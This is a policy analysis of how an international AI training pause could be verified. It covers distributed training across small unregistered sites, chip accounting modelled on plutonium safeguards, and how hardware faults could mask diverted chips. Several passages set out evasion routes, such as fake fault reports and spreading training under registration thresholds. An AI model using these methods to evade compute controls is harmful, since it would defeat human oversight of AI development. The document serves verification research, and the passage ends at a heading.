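MIRI's draft originally required registration of any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. Chips counted as one cluster if they were in the same place, were in machines linked at more than 25 gigabits a second, or were networked to work on a task together. The last condition already covered a network of small sites with slow links. But a ban isn't necessarily enforceable, as MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges. If inspectors found one of the sites, its owner could deny any connection to the others.

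To find out how much such a network could achieve, MIRI built a simulator. The full study appeared in May 2026 as Rahman (2026), *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* It assumes ordinary internet connections of 100 megabits a second, no more than 16 H100-equivalents per site, and about two years to finish. The simulator multiplies the operations the chips perform by an efficiency factor, η, which combines the losses from infrequent exchanges, from compression and from averaging copies that have drifted apart:

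useful compute = operations performed × η.

In the simulations, two sites with $1.6 million of hardware were enough for 10²⁴ FLOP of useful compute. Reaching 10²⁵ took 34 sites and $31 million, and reaching 10²⁶ took 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion.

These totals understate how far the networks would exceed a limit on operations. At 34 sites η is about 0.37, so the chips would perform about 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations to get 10²⁵ of useful compute. But the totals overstate the model's quality. Because the memory at each site limits the model's size, the simulated developer trains one that is too small for the compute used. Rahman estimates that a single data centre could produce an equally good model with 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

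MIRI's amended definition also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Without this limit, a site could use chips with a lot of memory for their speed and have more than three times as much memory while staying within the limit on computing power. The memory limit reduces the largest model that fits at an unregistered site from about 240 billion weights to 91 billion. To train a larger one, a developer would have to divide each copy among several sites, which wastes computation.

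According to MIRI's April summary, the amendment nearly doubles an evader's cost and requires five times as many sites. The full study gives the same fivefold increase in sites for a model of equal quality, but puts the extra cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP model at roughly 50 per cent. The amendment also does not affect the cheapest way to reach the draft's ceiling, because the two sites simulated for that method already fit within the memory limit.

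All these figures are extrapolations. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and at most 16 billion weights, then applied them to up to 250 times more copies. Covenant-72B was a useful check, and its compression worked much better than the simulator assumed. But nobody has published a run with hundreds of separate copies, and Cruz, who favours the rival approach of splitting up the model, expects diminishing returns beyond a couple of dozen. The result for two sites is therefore much more reliable than the one for 4,706.

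Honest owners could also break the amended rule without knowing it. According to Rahman's figures for a closely related chip, a single server with eight B200s has 1,536 gigabytes of memory and the computing power of about 18 H100s. A company that bought one and didn't register it would exceed both limits, even without a network.

### What inspectors could learn from one site

Suppose inspectors find a rented office with 16 H100s training a language model. The MIRI draft permits unregistered clusters of this size and small training runs. The office might belong to a start-up or a university group, or it might be one of 34 sites in a secret network. Rahman accepts that a regulator who found such a site might be unable to prove that it was part of a larger operation.

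The inspectors might still be able to prove the lesser offence of training without approval, because 16 H100s pass the approval threshold in about 18 days. If the records showed that the office had trained one model for three months, its owner would have broken the rules whether or not other sites were involved. The owner could reply that the chips had carried out many short runs, or had spent most of the time on inference. Even if the inspectors disproved this, they would not have evidence of a forbidden run.

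Finding a site in the first place may take a lot of luck. Suppose a country has 10,000 legal clusters of this size and 34 of them secretly work together. If inspectors visit n clusters at random, the chance that they miss all 34 is about

(1 − n/10,000)³⁴,

which falls to 5 per cent at about 840 visits. As a precedent for inspections, Rahman cites the United States and Russia, which inspected each other's nuclear facilities 18 times a year. At that rate, 840 visits would take 47 years. If the memory limit forced the network to use 170 sites, about 175 visits would be enough, but they would still take almost ten years. Inspectors would need a lead to tell them where to look.

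### Evidence that connects the sites

The most persuasive evidence linking two sites would probably be matching model weights. In Covenant-72B, every participant had the same weights after each exchange. Two groups that train separately from random starting weights would almost never arrive at the same billions of numbers, so a match would have an enormous likelihood ratio. The one common innocent explanation is that both owners downloaded the same public model. Inspectors could rule this out by checking the weights against published models, or by showing that both copies changed in the same way over several weeks. The comparison would be harder with Orion-100B's approach, because each site holds a different slice of the model and inspectors would have to show that the slices fit together.

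Other evidence is easier to collect but has more innocent explanations. The table includes Rahman's ratings of how effective the related countermeasures would be.

| Evidence | What would connect the sites | Innocent explanation | Against private groups | Against states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases and locations | One buyer or funder behind the chips at many sites | A reseller or university buys for unrelated users | High, with a registry that verifies location | Medium |
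| A whistleblower | Testimony that the sites train one model | The person knows only one site, or misunderstood a legal project | High | Low |
| Technicians' visits | One team installs the same software everywhere | A contractor serves unrelated customers | Not rated | Not rated |
| Internet traffic | Sites send similar amounts of data at the same times | Backups, video or cloud storage | Very low | Very low |
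| A surprise inspection | Unpublished weights or records naming other sites | Both sites use the same public model or software | Medium | Medium |

The sites have to communicate, but their traffic would be hard to recognize. Rahman's simulated sites use less than 40 megabits a second, which is within the range of an ordinary household connection, and encryption hides the content. Governments could make the training more expensive by slowing the internet. At 10 megabits a second, the hardware for 10²⁵ FLOP would cost $2.8 billion instead of $31 million. But they would have to slow everyone else's internet as well, which Rahman rejects as politically unacceptable.

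Records held by a third party may be more useful to a verifier than network traffic. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged their updates through a commercial storage service. Someone watching one participant's connection would have seen only that it used a popular cloud company, but the company's records could have linked the participants to one another. A verifier would need the right to demand such records, including from companies in other countries.

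Purchases become easier to notice as the network grows. Rahman estimates that the hardware for a model on the scale of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B would cost $441 million, and an auditor might well ask who paid for it, whereas an order for $1.6 million of chips could come from any university. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking the chips themselves rather than searching for secret data centres, partly because distributed training can make many sites act as one. This approach works only if few chips escape the count, and current hardware lacks the devices that would let a chip report its location.

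### Could such a network stay secret?

MIRI's April summary calls secret training across many small sites highly unlikely. It argues that a network would need tens of thousands of sites, technicians would have to visit each one, and nobody could guarantee that every technician would keep quiet. An inspection of one site might then expose the rest.

The argument is strong for a network of that size, but the simulations reach the draft's ceiling with two sites and ten times the ceiling with 34. Suppose each site needs two people who understand what they are working on, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody talks is 0.99 to the power of the number of people:

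- 2 sites, 4 people: 96 per cent
- 34 sites, 68 people: 50 per cent
- 170 sites, 340 people: 3 per cent

The 1 per cent is illustrative, and a state could probably lower it by choosing loyal staff and punishing leaks. At 0.1 per cent, the 170-site network would have a 71 per cent chance of staying secret. This is why Rahman rates whistleblower programmes high against private groups and low against states. A technician who services only one site may have nothing to report, because its machines look like anyone else's.

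Rahman's full study is more cautious than the April summary. Rahman expects a combination of chip tracking, whistleblowers, inspections and ordinary intelligence work to reveal hidden networks, but accepts that no single tool would defeat a determined state. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its recent papers describes the extra cost of distributed training as "unappealing, but not prohibitive" for those with a motive to cheat.

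Others doubt that monitoring can keep up. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that if distributed training keeps improving, large runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade. It cites a sceptic, Mueller, who argues that AI computing is just distributed computing and that governing it would require unrealistic control over computers in general. Mueller's argument goes too far for the near future, since even the small sites in Rahman's simulations use specialised chips that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars per site. But a verifier still can't rely on finding large buildings. The best chance of detecting a small network may be to notice that a few dozen chips are missing before anyone switches them on.

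## Counting chips and explaining the missing ones

To notice that a few dozen chips are missing, a verifier has to know how many there should be and how many disappear for ordinary reasons. Nuclear inspectors have had the same problem with plutonium for decades, and at large plants they still can't always tell a theft from a measurement error.

### Plutonium that may or may not be missing

Reactors produce plutonium in their fuel, and a reprocessing plant dissolves the used fuel to extract it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, tries to make sure that nobody diverts the plutonium to weapons. The operator keeps accounts and, usually once a year, measures everything in the plant. The difference between the accounts and the measurement is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

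MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 7,500 kg and ships 7,400 kg. It should have 600 kg left. If the operator finds only 580 kg, the MUF is 20 kg.

Someone may have stolen the 20 kg, or the operator may have overestimated how much plutonium was in the fuel that arrived. All four terms come from measurements of liquids, powders and scrap, and each has some error, so the MUF is almost never exactly zero even when nobody has taken any plutonium.

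The IAEA defines 8 kg of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb, as a "significant quantity". It aims to detect the loss of that much within a month, according to *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005). In that paper, Lyman, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, revisits a 1990 calculation by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for a large reprocessing plant planned at Rokkasho in Japan.

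Let σ be the standard deviation of the error in the MUF. If the errors follow a bell curve, an honest plant will show a shortfall of more than 1.645σ in 5 per cent of years, so an alarm set at that level has a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. For the alarm to go off 95 per cent of the time, a thief would have to take another 1.645σ on top of that. The smallest loss that the accounts can reliably reveal is therefore

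E = 3.29 × σ.

Miller took σ to be 1 per cent of the plutonium that passes through the plant between stocktakes. His result implies a throughput of about 7,480 kg a year:

E = 3.29 × 0.01 × 7,480 ≈ 246 kg,

which is more than 30 significant quantities. The loss of just one would barely show. It would raise the chance of an alarm from 5 per cent to about 6.2 per cent, so the alarm would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.24.

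More frequent stocktakes would help, because less plutonium would pass through the plant between them. With weekly stocktakes, E would fall to about 4.7 kg, and a sudden loss of 8 kg would stand out. But a full stocktake takes about a week, since the operator has to empty and clean the equipment. To get weekly figures, the operator would have to estimate what is in the tanks and pipes while the plant is running, and those estimates have their own errors.

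For a time, the IAEA used a working standard based on E, the loss it could realistically detect. It dropped the standard from the criteria it issued in 1991. Lyman notes that some people saw this as an attempt to tighten the rules, but thinks it could also have been a way to hide how weak the accounting was. Negotiators of an AI agreement would also have to choose whether to base the permitted discrepancy on how many missing chips are dangerous or on how many a verifier can detect.

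### Shortfalls at Tokai and Sellafield

At a nuclear fuel factory in Tokai, Japan, plutonium powder began sticking to the equipment and collecting in cracks soon after the plant opened in 1988. The operator, PNC, worked with Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US on a system to measure this residue without dismantling the sealed boxes that held it, but the readings were uncertain by about 15 per cent. By 1994 the material unaccounted for (MUF) had grown to about 69 kg. Fifteen per cent of that is more than 10 kg, so even if all of it was residue, the readings couldn't rule out that enough plutonium for a bomb had been removed.

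The IAEA wanted PNC to cut the boxes open and remove the powder. PNC resisted until the Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington pressure group, made the shortfall public in 1994. PNC then shut the plant, spent $100 million on cleaning out and replacing equipment, and announced in November 1996 that the MUF was below 10 kg. Recovering the powder reduced the uncertainty far more than another measurement would have, but it took over two years, and the remainder could still have exceeded a significant quantity.

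A reprocessing plant at Tokai had a larger gap. In January 2003, Japan admitted that since 1977 the plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium than was estimated to be in the fuel it received. A few months later, the government attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 29 kg to radioactive decay and 12 kg to discarded fuel casings, which left 59 kg unexplained. Plutonium really is lost in all three ways, but Lyman questions how anyone could have worked out such precise amounts, given how hard it is to measure plutonium in waste.

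In Britain, an audit published in February 2005 showed a plutonium MUF of 29.6 kg at Sellafield, or more than three significant quantities. The operator, BNFL, insisted that this didn't mean anyone had removed material, and described its accounting methods as best practice. In May, the public learned that a pipe in Sellafield's Thorp plant had leaked for about eight months before the plant's accountants noticed. The escaped liquid contained about 190 kg of plutonium. Lyman doesn't suggest that the leak explains the audit figure, but the leak shows that a plant can accidentally lose track of enough plutonium for many bombs without anyone noticing for months.

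Lyman reports no proven theft in any of these cases, but he argues that inspectors should accept more false alarms, as airport security does, to catch smaller losses. However, the false alarm at Tokai took years to resolve, whereas an airport can resolve one in minutes. A false alarm could also lead one rival state to accuse another.

### How many missing chips would matter

A verifier could apply the MUF equation to a country's chips. It would add the chips made or imported to the opening stock, subtract those exported or scrapped, and compare the result with the number inspectors find. Chips are much easier to count than plutonium because they are separate objects with serial numbers. If every chip were on a register, the measurement error would be close to zero.

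The number of missing chips that matters depends on the training limit. At the speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, one H100 running for 100 days performs

(4 × 10¹⁴) × (8.64 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP.

A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in the MIRI draft, would then take about 290 chips, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 29,000.

Suppose, for illustration, that there are 10 million chips to account for. An error of 1 per cent is 100,000 chips. Working together, they could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours and one of 10²⁶ in 29 days. To rule out a hidden run completed within 100 days, the count would have to be accurate to about 0.3 per cent for a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, and to 0.003 per cent for a limit of 10²⁴. Even that would not rule out a slower run, because an error of 0.003 per cent is 300 chips, and a cheat who could wait two years would need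 only about 40 to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

With a complete register, inspectors could pick serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips instead of checking every one. If 290 of the 10 million were gone, they would have to check about 103,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If 29,000 were gone, about 1,030 checks would be enough.

Working out why a chip was missing would be harder. If one chip in 1,000 disappears through theft, sloppy records or unreported disposal, 10,000 would be missing without any cheating. The verifier would have to notice 290 more. Even if it knew the ordinary loss rate to within 3 per cent, its estimate of ordinary losses could be off by 300 chips, which is more than the hidden run needs.

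### Nobody knows the opening stock

There is no register of the world's AI chips, so the first term in the equation is an estimate. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total sold by the end of 2025 at around 20 million H100-equivalents. About 16 million of those were running if chips took three months to go from sale to use, and about 12 million if they took six. The other four to eight million would have been in warehouses, on ships or in unfinished buildings, where an inspector might not find them.

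The stock has grown a great deal since then. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If sales keep up that pace through 2026, the stock will reach roughly 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year.

These figures come mostly from company accounts. For Nvidia, Epoch AI divides the revenue from each generation of chips by an estimated average price, so small differences in price noticeably change the count. It estimates that the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, brought in about $126 billion outside China. That would be 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or about 5 million at $25,000.

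Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provided a rare check on the method when he disclosed sales up to October 2025, again excluding China. He reported 4 million Hopper chips, and Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million. For the newer Blackwell generation, Huang reported 6 million, but he counted the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately, so his figure amounts to 3 million chips. The model estimated 2.54 million. An agreement would have to define "chip", or an honest declaration could look wrong by a factor of two.

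Nvidia is also the company for which Epoch AI has the best evidence. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the top of a typical 90 per cent range is about twice the bottom, and the database doesn't subtract retired chips. In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) corrected an error in its figures on who owns the chips. It had failed to subtract the software company Oracle's chips from a category for other owners, which inflated the world total by around a million H100-equivalents, or about 5 per cent. The same error in a treaty declaration would have made around a million chips appear to be missing, though they had never existed.

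A verifier would get a better count if Nvidia and its competitors had to open their sales records. Each manufacturer knows exactly how many chips it has sold, but it may know only the first buyer, and chips can change hands several times before an agreement begins. Outsiders can't locate all of these chips by looking for data centres. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* mapped 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute.

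### How new and old chips leave the accounts

After the opening count, chips could still go missing at the factory. Chipmakers cut many chips from one disc of silicon, and tiny defects ruin some of them. The share that works is called the yield. A plant that starts 1.25 million chips a year with a yield of 80 per cent produces a million good ones. If it declared a yield of 79 per cent, it could keep 12,500 working chips undeclared, enough for 43 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP. Yields change as engineers improve a process, so a one-point difference wouldn't look suspicious. The verifier could compare the declared output with purchases of the fast memory that AI chips need, but some memory fails too, so a mismatch could be innocent.

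Owners could also hide working chips by reporting them as scrapped. Epoch AI thinks chips typically last three to six years. If the average is five, and the stock has stopped growing, owners of 10 million chips will retire about 2 million a year. If 1 per cent of those retirements were faked, 20,000 chips would be free for other uses. An agreement could close this gap relatively easily by keeping each chip on its owner's account until an inspector had seen it destroyed. An honest company that threw its broken chips away would then be breaking a rule it knew about.

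Resale is harder to follow, particularly across borders. If a company sells 1,000 used chips and the buyer never registers them, the accounts show a shortfall even though the chips may be in legal use. The paperwork may also be false. The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026) describes how customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport found AI chips worth about $13 million in 72 servers that the documents listed as computer components. If each server held eight chips, as is common, and the chips were about as fast as H100s, they could have completed two runs of 10²⁴ FLOP each in 100 days.

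Two countries' customs records can show the same kind of gap as the one between fuel sent and plutonium received at Tokai. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. Epoch AI says the gap is consistent with $3 billion worth of smuggled chips. The gap could also arise if the two customs services classified the same machines differently or used different rules for goods in transit. The dollar totals also don't show how many of the servers contained AI chips.

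### Estimates of smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have supplied many. Three groups have tried to estimate how many: the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington; ChinaTalk, a newsletter that covers Chinese technology; and Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most recent estimate and compares all three.

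| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Up to the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Up to the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch AI's central estimate would be about a third of all the AI compute in China. The low and high ends of its range differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, which could carry out 45 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days.

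The three estimates overlap, but they aren't independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and projected it forward. Epoch AI used two methods, one of which relies heavily on CNAS. That method multiplies the number of sellers in China by how much each one sells, which gives about 700,000 H100-equivalents. If CNAS misjudged the number of sellers, the error would affect all three estimates.

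Epoch AI's other method starts from indictments and news reports, which allege the diversion of about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI then has to guess what share of all smuggling has come to light, which it does partly from detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its estimates range from 10 to 80 per cent, with a median of 25. Before any allowance for false or exaggerated allegations, the total would be about 350,000 if 80 per cent has been detected and 2.8 million if only 10 per cent has.

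Two cases make up almost 90 per cent of the alleged total, and both are uncertain. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion through a front company, but the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth in China. The other case, which resembles a MUF calculation, involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to press reports that Epoch AI quotes. Nvidia catalogued about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, which leaves a gap of about 50,000.

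Epoch AI counts those 50,000 chips as about 111,000 H100-equivalents because most are newer models. They would be enough for almost four runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. But chips in storage, in transit or at a site that Nvidia hadn't catalogued would produce the same gap, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none were diverted. C4ADS (2026), an American research group that studies illicit networks, found that some of Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China. That is a good reason to ask where the chips are, but it doesn't show where any of them are.

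Direct evidence covers far fewer chips. In Chinese government records for July 2025 to January 2026, C4ADS found purchases of at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips by universities and research institutes. In trade data for 2023 to 2025, it found 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million in total. C4ADS says these findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume, which is probably right because many buyers and sellers leave no public record. By contrast, CNAS (2025) found 132 online listings in China that implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s at the end of 2024, but it called the data patchy and likely unreliable. Several brokers may have been advertising the same chips.

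A verifier who started with China's total compute instead of the smuggled part would face a similar range. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The estimate includes chips in other countries that Chinese companies use over the internet. Those chips would have to appear only in the host state's accounts, or the world total would count them twice.

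Smuggling makes a missing chip weaker evidence of a hidden training run. The smugglers were evading export controls, and most of their customers may have wanted the chips for ordinary business. If an agreement started tomorrow, hundreds of thousands of chips might be unaccounted for because of earlier trades. Their owners would also have a reason not to declare them, since doing so could expose their suppliers to prosecution in the United States. An amnesty for chips declared by a deadline would remove that reason. Chips that stayed hidden would then be more suspicious, although some owners would still distrust the offer.

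### Why chips are not like plutonium

Chips are in some ways easier to account for than plutonium. Inspectors can count the same chip every month without shutting it down or opening pipes, as they may have to for plutonium, and they could attach a tag that shows if someone has moved it. Someone could turn a few kilograms of missing plutonium into a bomb within weeks, but 290 missing chips would still need power, cooling and months to complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. Missing chips also wear out, while plutonium from a 1970s reactor is still usable in a weapon today.

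Ageing helps less than it seems to, though. A three-year-old chip that still works is as fast as it was when new. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, as in the estimate that the MIRI team cites, the same hidden chip could do what would have taken 27 chips three years earlier.

Chip accounts would also cover far more owners than plutonium accounts do. Large amounts of separated plutonium exist only at a small number of guarded plants, and nobody can legally sell it online. AI chips are ordinary commercial goods owned by thousands of companies and universities. A chip can go missing for many more innocent reasons, so a missing chip is much weaker evidence of a forbidden project than missing plutonium would be.

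The biggest difference from nuclear accounting is that an AI agreement would begin with millions of chips that no government has ever registered. Old nuclear sites have a similar problem with poorly recorded scrap, but most plants have kept accounts from the start. Manufacturers could register every new chip before it left the factory, and if production continued to grow, the unregistered chips would soon be a small share of the total. At the growth rate assumed above, chips sold before 2026 already make up only about 40 per cent of the stock. But the number of unregistered chips would fall only as chips broke down or their owners declared them, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need only 290 of them.

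## Tampering or malfunction in monitored hardware

Some of the chips registered with a verifier will break, as will some of the devices fitted to monitor them. A chip that stops reporting may have burned out, or its owner may have moved it to a secret cluster. Faults are so common in large data centres that someone cheating slowly could pass off the violations as faults.

### What the devices would do

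A hardware-enabled mechanism is a device in or attached to an AI chip that reports or restricts what the chip does. Such devices could do several jobs:

- Sign usage records. The chip logs its activity and adds a digital signature, a number calculated from the log and a secret key stored in the hardware. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the log came from that chip and that nobody has changed it since.
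- Attest to firmware, the built-in software that controls a device. The chip calculates a short fingerprint of its firmware and signs it, and the verifier compares it with the fingerprint of the approved version.
- Check location. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that takes 10 milliseconds must come from within 1,500 km. Replies to several servers narrow down the area.
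- Show physical interference. Someone who opens a sealed enclosure leaves a broken seal or other visible damage.

Scher and Thiergart describe a device that combines several of these functions. A secure processor sits next to the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure, and interference could make the chip destroy itself. They estimate that the device would take one to two years to develop, plus another year to manufacture and fit to existing chips.

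*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Five include tamper-proof cameras, four include monitoring built into the chips, and the same four include separate monitoring devices.

### Three guarantees for the readings

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detects training from a chip's own counters, so it is only as reliable as the readings it receives. They set out three guarantees the hardware would have to provide.

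The readings must come from a source that the operator can't alter. Otherwise, software under the operator's control could report false numbers.

Each chip must sign the readings it sends to the verifier, so that nobody can substitute another chip's readings. An operator could still record a day of innocent signed readings and send them again later. To prevent this, the verifier sends a new random number each time, and the chip includes it in the signed message.

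The verifier must also know that the monitoring software is genuine. With secure boot, the hardware checks each piece of software before running it, which would stop an operator from installing a version of the monitor that labels everything as inference.

Even with all three guarantees, a reading can be wrong. A faulty power sensor would produce bad readings with perfectly valid signatures.

Products on the market in 2026 provide only parts of this system. Nvidia's chips have had the counters for years, and some AI chips also have secure boot and can sign a statement identifying the program they are running. But a protected path from the sensor to the verifier was still a research goal in September 2026, according to Gargiulo and Kulp.

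Baker and colleagues doubt that the existing security features would withstand a determined state. Nvidia's leading chips have no separate module reserved for security. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in comparable features made by Intel and AMD. Manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in the hardware itself after production, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Discovering a flaw would also cast doubt on honest operators' old records, because those operators couldn't easily prove that they had never exploited it.

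### Innocent events that look like interference

Each device can raise an alarm for reasons that have nothing to do with cheating.

| Device | What the verifier would notice | Innocent causes |
|---|---|---|
| Signed usage record | A gap, or no record at all | A failed chip, a restart, a full disk, a lost connection |
| Firmware attestation | An unfamiliar fingerprint | A security update, a firmware bug, a replacement part |
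| Location check | A slow reply or none | Heavy traffic, a rerouted cable, a chip away for repair |
| Power meter or network tap | Missing or contradictory readings | A loose cable, a badly calibrated sensor, a slow chip |
| Seal or enclosure | A crack, a gap or a broken seal | Heat, vibration, age, a technician's mistake |
| Camera | A period without pictures | A power cut, a failed lens, a full memory card |

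A chip can seem to disappear while it is still in its slot. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026) analysed 69 incidents at GWDG, a German computing centre. In 24 of them, a chip "fell off bus", meaning the computer could no longer communicate with it. The usual remedy is to restart the machine. A remote verifier would see only that the chip had stopped responding.

Firmware bugs can interrupt usage records too. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug at Meta that made storage drives read-only. If a chip's usage log had been on one of those drives, it would have stopped.

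Some accidental faults affect the parts a verifier would most want to trust. Nvidia's chips contain a "GPU System Processor", which handles general management tasks. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) found that this processor was the most failure-prone part of the chips in a large American research system. If the monitoring depended on it, many chips that no one had tampered with would stop reporting.

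Slow chips are particularly hard to interpret. Baker and colleagues would treat unnecessarily slow declared work as a sign of undeclared computing, since the chips might also be doing something else. However, *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report from Lablup, which manages AI clusters, cites a study in which 59 per cent of large training jobs had slow components, with an average delay of about 35 per cent. These components may not produce an error code.

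Engineers also interrupt training runs themselves. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports 9,582 manual interruptions in three months, mostly to change code or test new settings. A verifier who investigated every interruption would spend most of their time on ordinary engineering.

### How often chips fail

A widely used set of failure figures comes from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), in which Meta described training its Llama 3 models. Meta listed 148 faulty chips during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. At that rate, a million chips would have

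148 / (54 × 16,384) × 1,000,000 ≈ 167 faults a day.

(Meta's figures don't quite agree. It gives these faults as 30.1 per cent of 419 unexpected interruptions, which would be about 126 faults, or 142 a day among a million chips.)

Those figures are now out of date. In a more recent training job on about 32,000 chips, Salpekar and colleagues recorded 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day and attributed 7.4 per cent of them to faulty computation in the chips. If each server held eight chips, a million chips would have about 21 such faults a day, an eighth of the earlier rate. They credit the drop to work on specific faults and quicker removal of malfunctioning chips.

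The rate also depends on which faults are counted.

| Source | Faults counted | Faults a day per million chips |
|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Faulty chips | 167 |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | All problems with the chips, including their memory | 278 |
| Salpekar and colleagues | Faulty computation | 21 |
| Salpekar and colleagues | Faulty computation, memory and temperature problems | 91 |
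| Lablup | Chip failures with an error code | 361 |

Lablup's figure is very uncertain because it rests on only ten failures among 504 chips in 55 days. The true rate could easily be anywhere from about 170 to 660 failures per million chips per day.

Even in Meta's newer figures, the failure rate per chip isn't constant. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure of some kind every 18 minutes on 100,000 chips, which is almost three times as many failures per chip as they recorded on 32,000. Memory caused more interruptions than anything else in their job, whereas Cui found that memory was more than 30 times as reliable as the rest of the chip's hardware. The two studies covered different systems and counted errors differently, and a verifier comparing two countries' data centres would have the same difficulty.

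### Five false reports a day

An operator with a million monitored chips could falsely report five of them as broken each day and move them to a hidden site. After 58 days it would have 290 chips there, enough to complete a forbidden run in another 100 days.

If real faults average 167 a day and occur independently, the daily number typically varies by about √167 ≈ 13, so nobody would notice five false reports in a single day's figures. Even if the verifier knew that the operator was cheating, 97 per cent of the operator's fault reports would still be true.

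Over time, the false reports add up faster than the random variation. With λ real faults a day, f false reports a day and T days of records, the false reports add fT to the total, while the random variation is about √(λT). With the same error rates as in the plutonium example, the verifier needs roughly

fT ≥ 3.29 × √(λT), so T ≥ λ × (3.29 / f)².

With 167 real faults a day, detecting five false ones a day would take about 72 days, by which time the operator would have 360 chips. At the newer rate of 21 real faults a day, detection would take about nine days.

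But this calculation assumes that the verifier knows the true failure rate. At the older rate, the operator would report about 61,000 real faults and 1,825 false ones in a year. The extra 3 per cent is far more than random variation would produce, but a true failure rate 3 per cent higher than expected would have the same effect. At the newer rate of 21 a day, the true rate would have to be almost a quarter higher than expected to account for the false reports. A more patient operator could report one false fault a day and still have 365 chips after a year. To notice that, the verifier would need to know the true failure rate to within 0.6 per cent if it was close to the older figure, or about 5 per cent if it was close to the newer one.

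Meta's 148 faults are too few to measure the normal fault rate precisely. The 95 per cent margin of error on that count is about 16 per cent, and reducing it to 3 per cent would take almost 4,300 faults. A million untampered chips would produce that many in about a month at the older rate, but the verifier would have to know that they were untampered and that their age, cooling and workload matched those of the chips under suspicion.

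Faults also cluster, which makes the totals more variable. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions caused by numerical errors to only seven servers. If all faults came in groups of about five, detecting the false reports would take about a year instead of 72 days.

An operator could also exploit an outdated average. If it cut its real rate from 167 faults a day to 21 but kept reporting 167, it could remove 146 chips a day without changing its reported figures, and would have 290 within two days.

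### Broken seals and cameras that stop recording

The IAEA uses seals and cameras to keep track of nuclear material between inspections. If a seal breaks or a camera stops, the agency can no longer be sure that nobody has touched the material, but this doesn't prove theft. Baker and colleagues report that the IAEA often responds to some ambiguous findings by establishing the inventory again, which is slow and expensive.

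That remedy didn't fully work at Karaj in Iran, where a workshop made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The site was attacked in June 2021, and Iran blamed Israel. When IAEA inspectors examined their four cameras in September, they found one destroyed, with its storage unit missing, and another badly damaged. Iran didn't agree to replacements until December. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said he had doubts about the missing footage. The attack could explain the damage, but it could also have given Iran a chance to remove the recordings. New cameras couldn't show what the workshop had made in the meantime.

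After any long monitoring outage, an AI verifier would face the same problem that inspectors faced at Karaj. It could count the chips and confirm that none were missing, but this wouldn't show what they had computed. In seven hours, 100,000 H100s could complete a forbidden training run, and the operator could then delete the logs and store the finished model on a few drives.

### What the remedies leave unsettled

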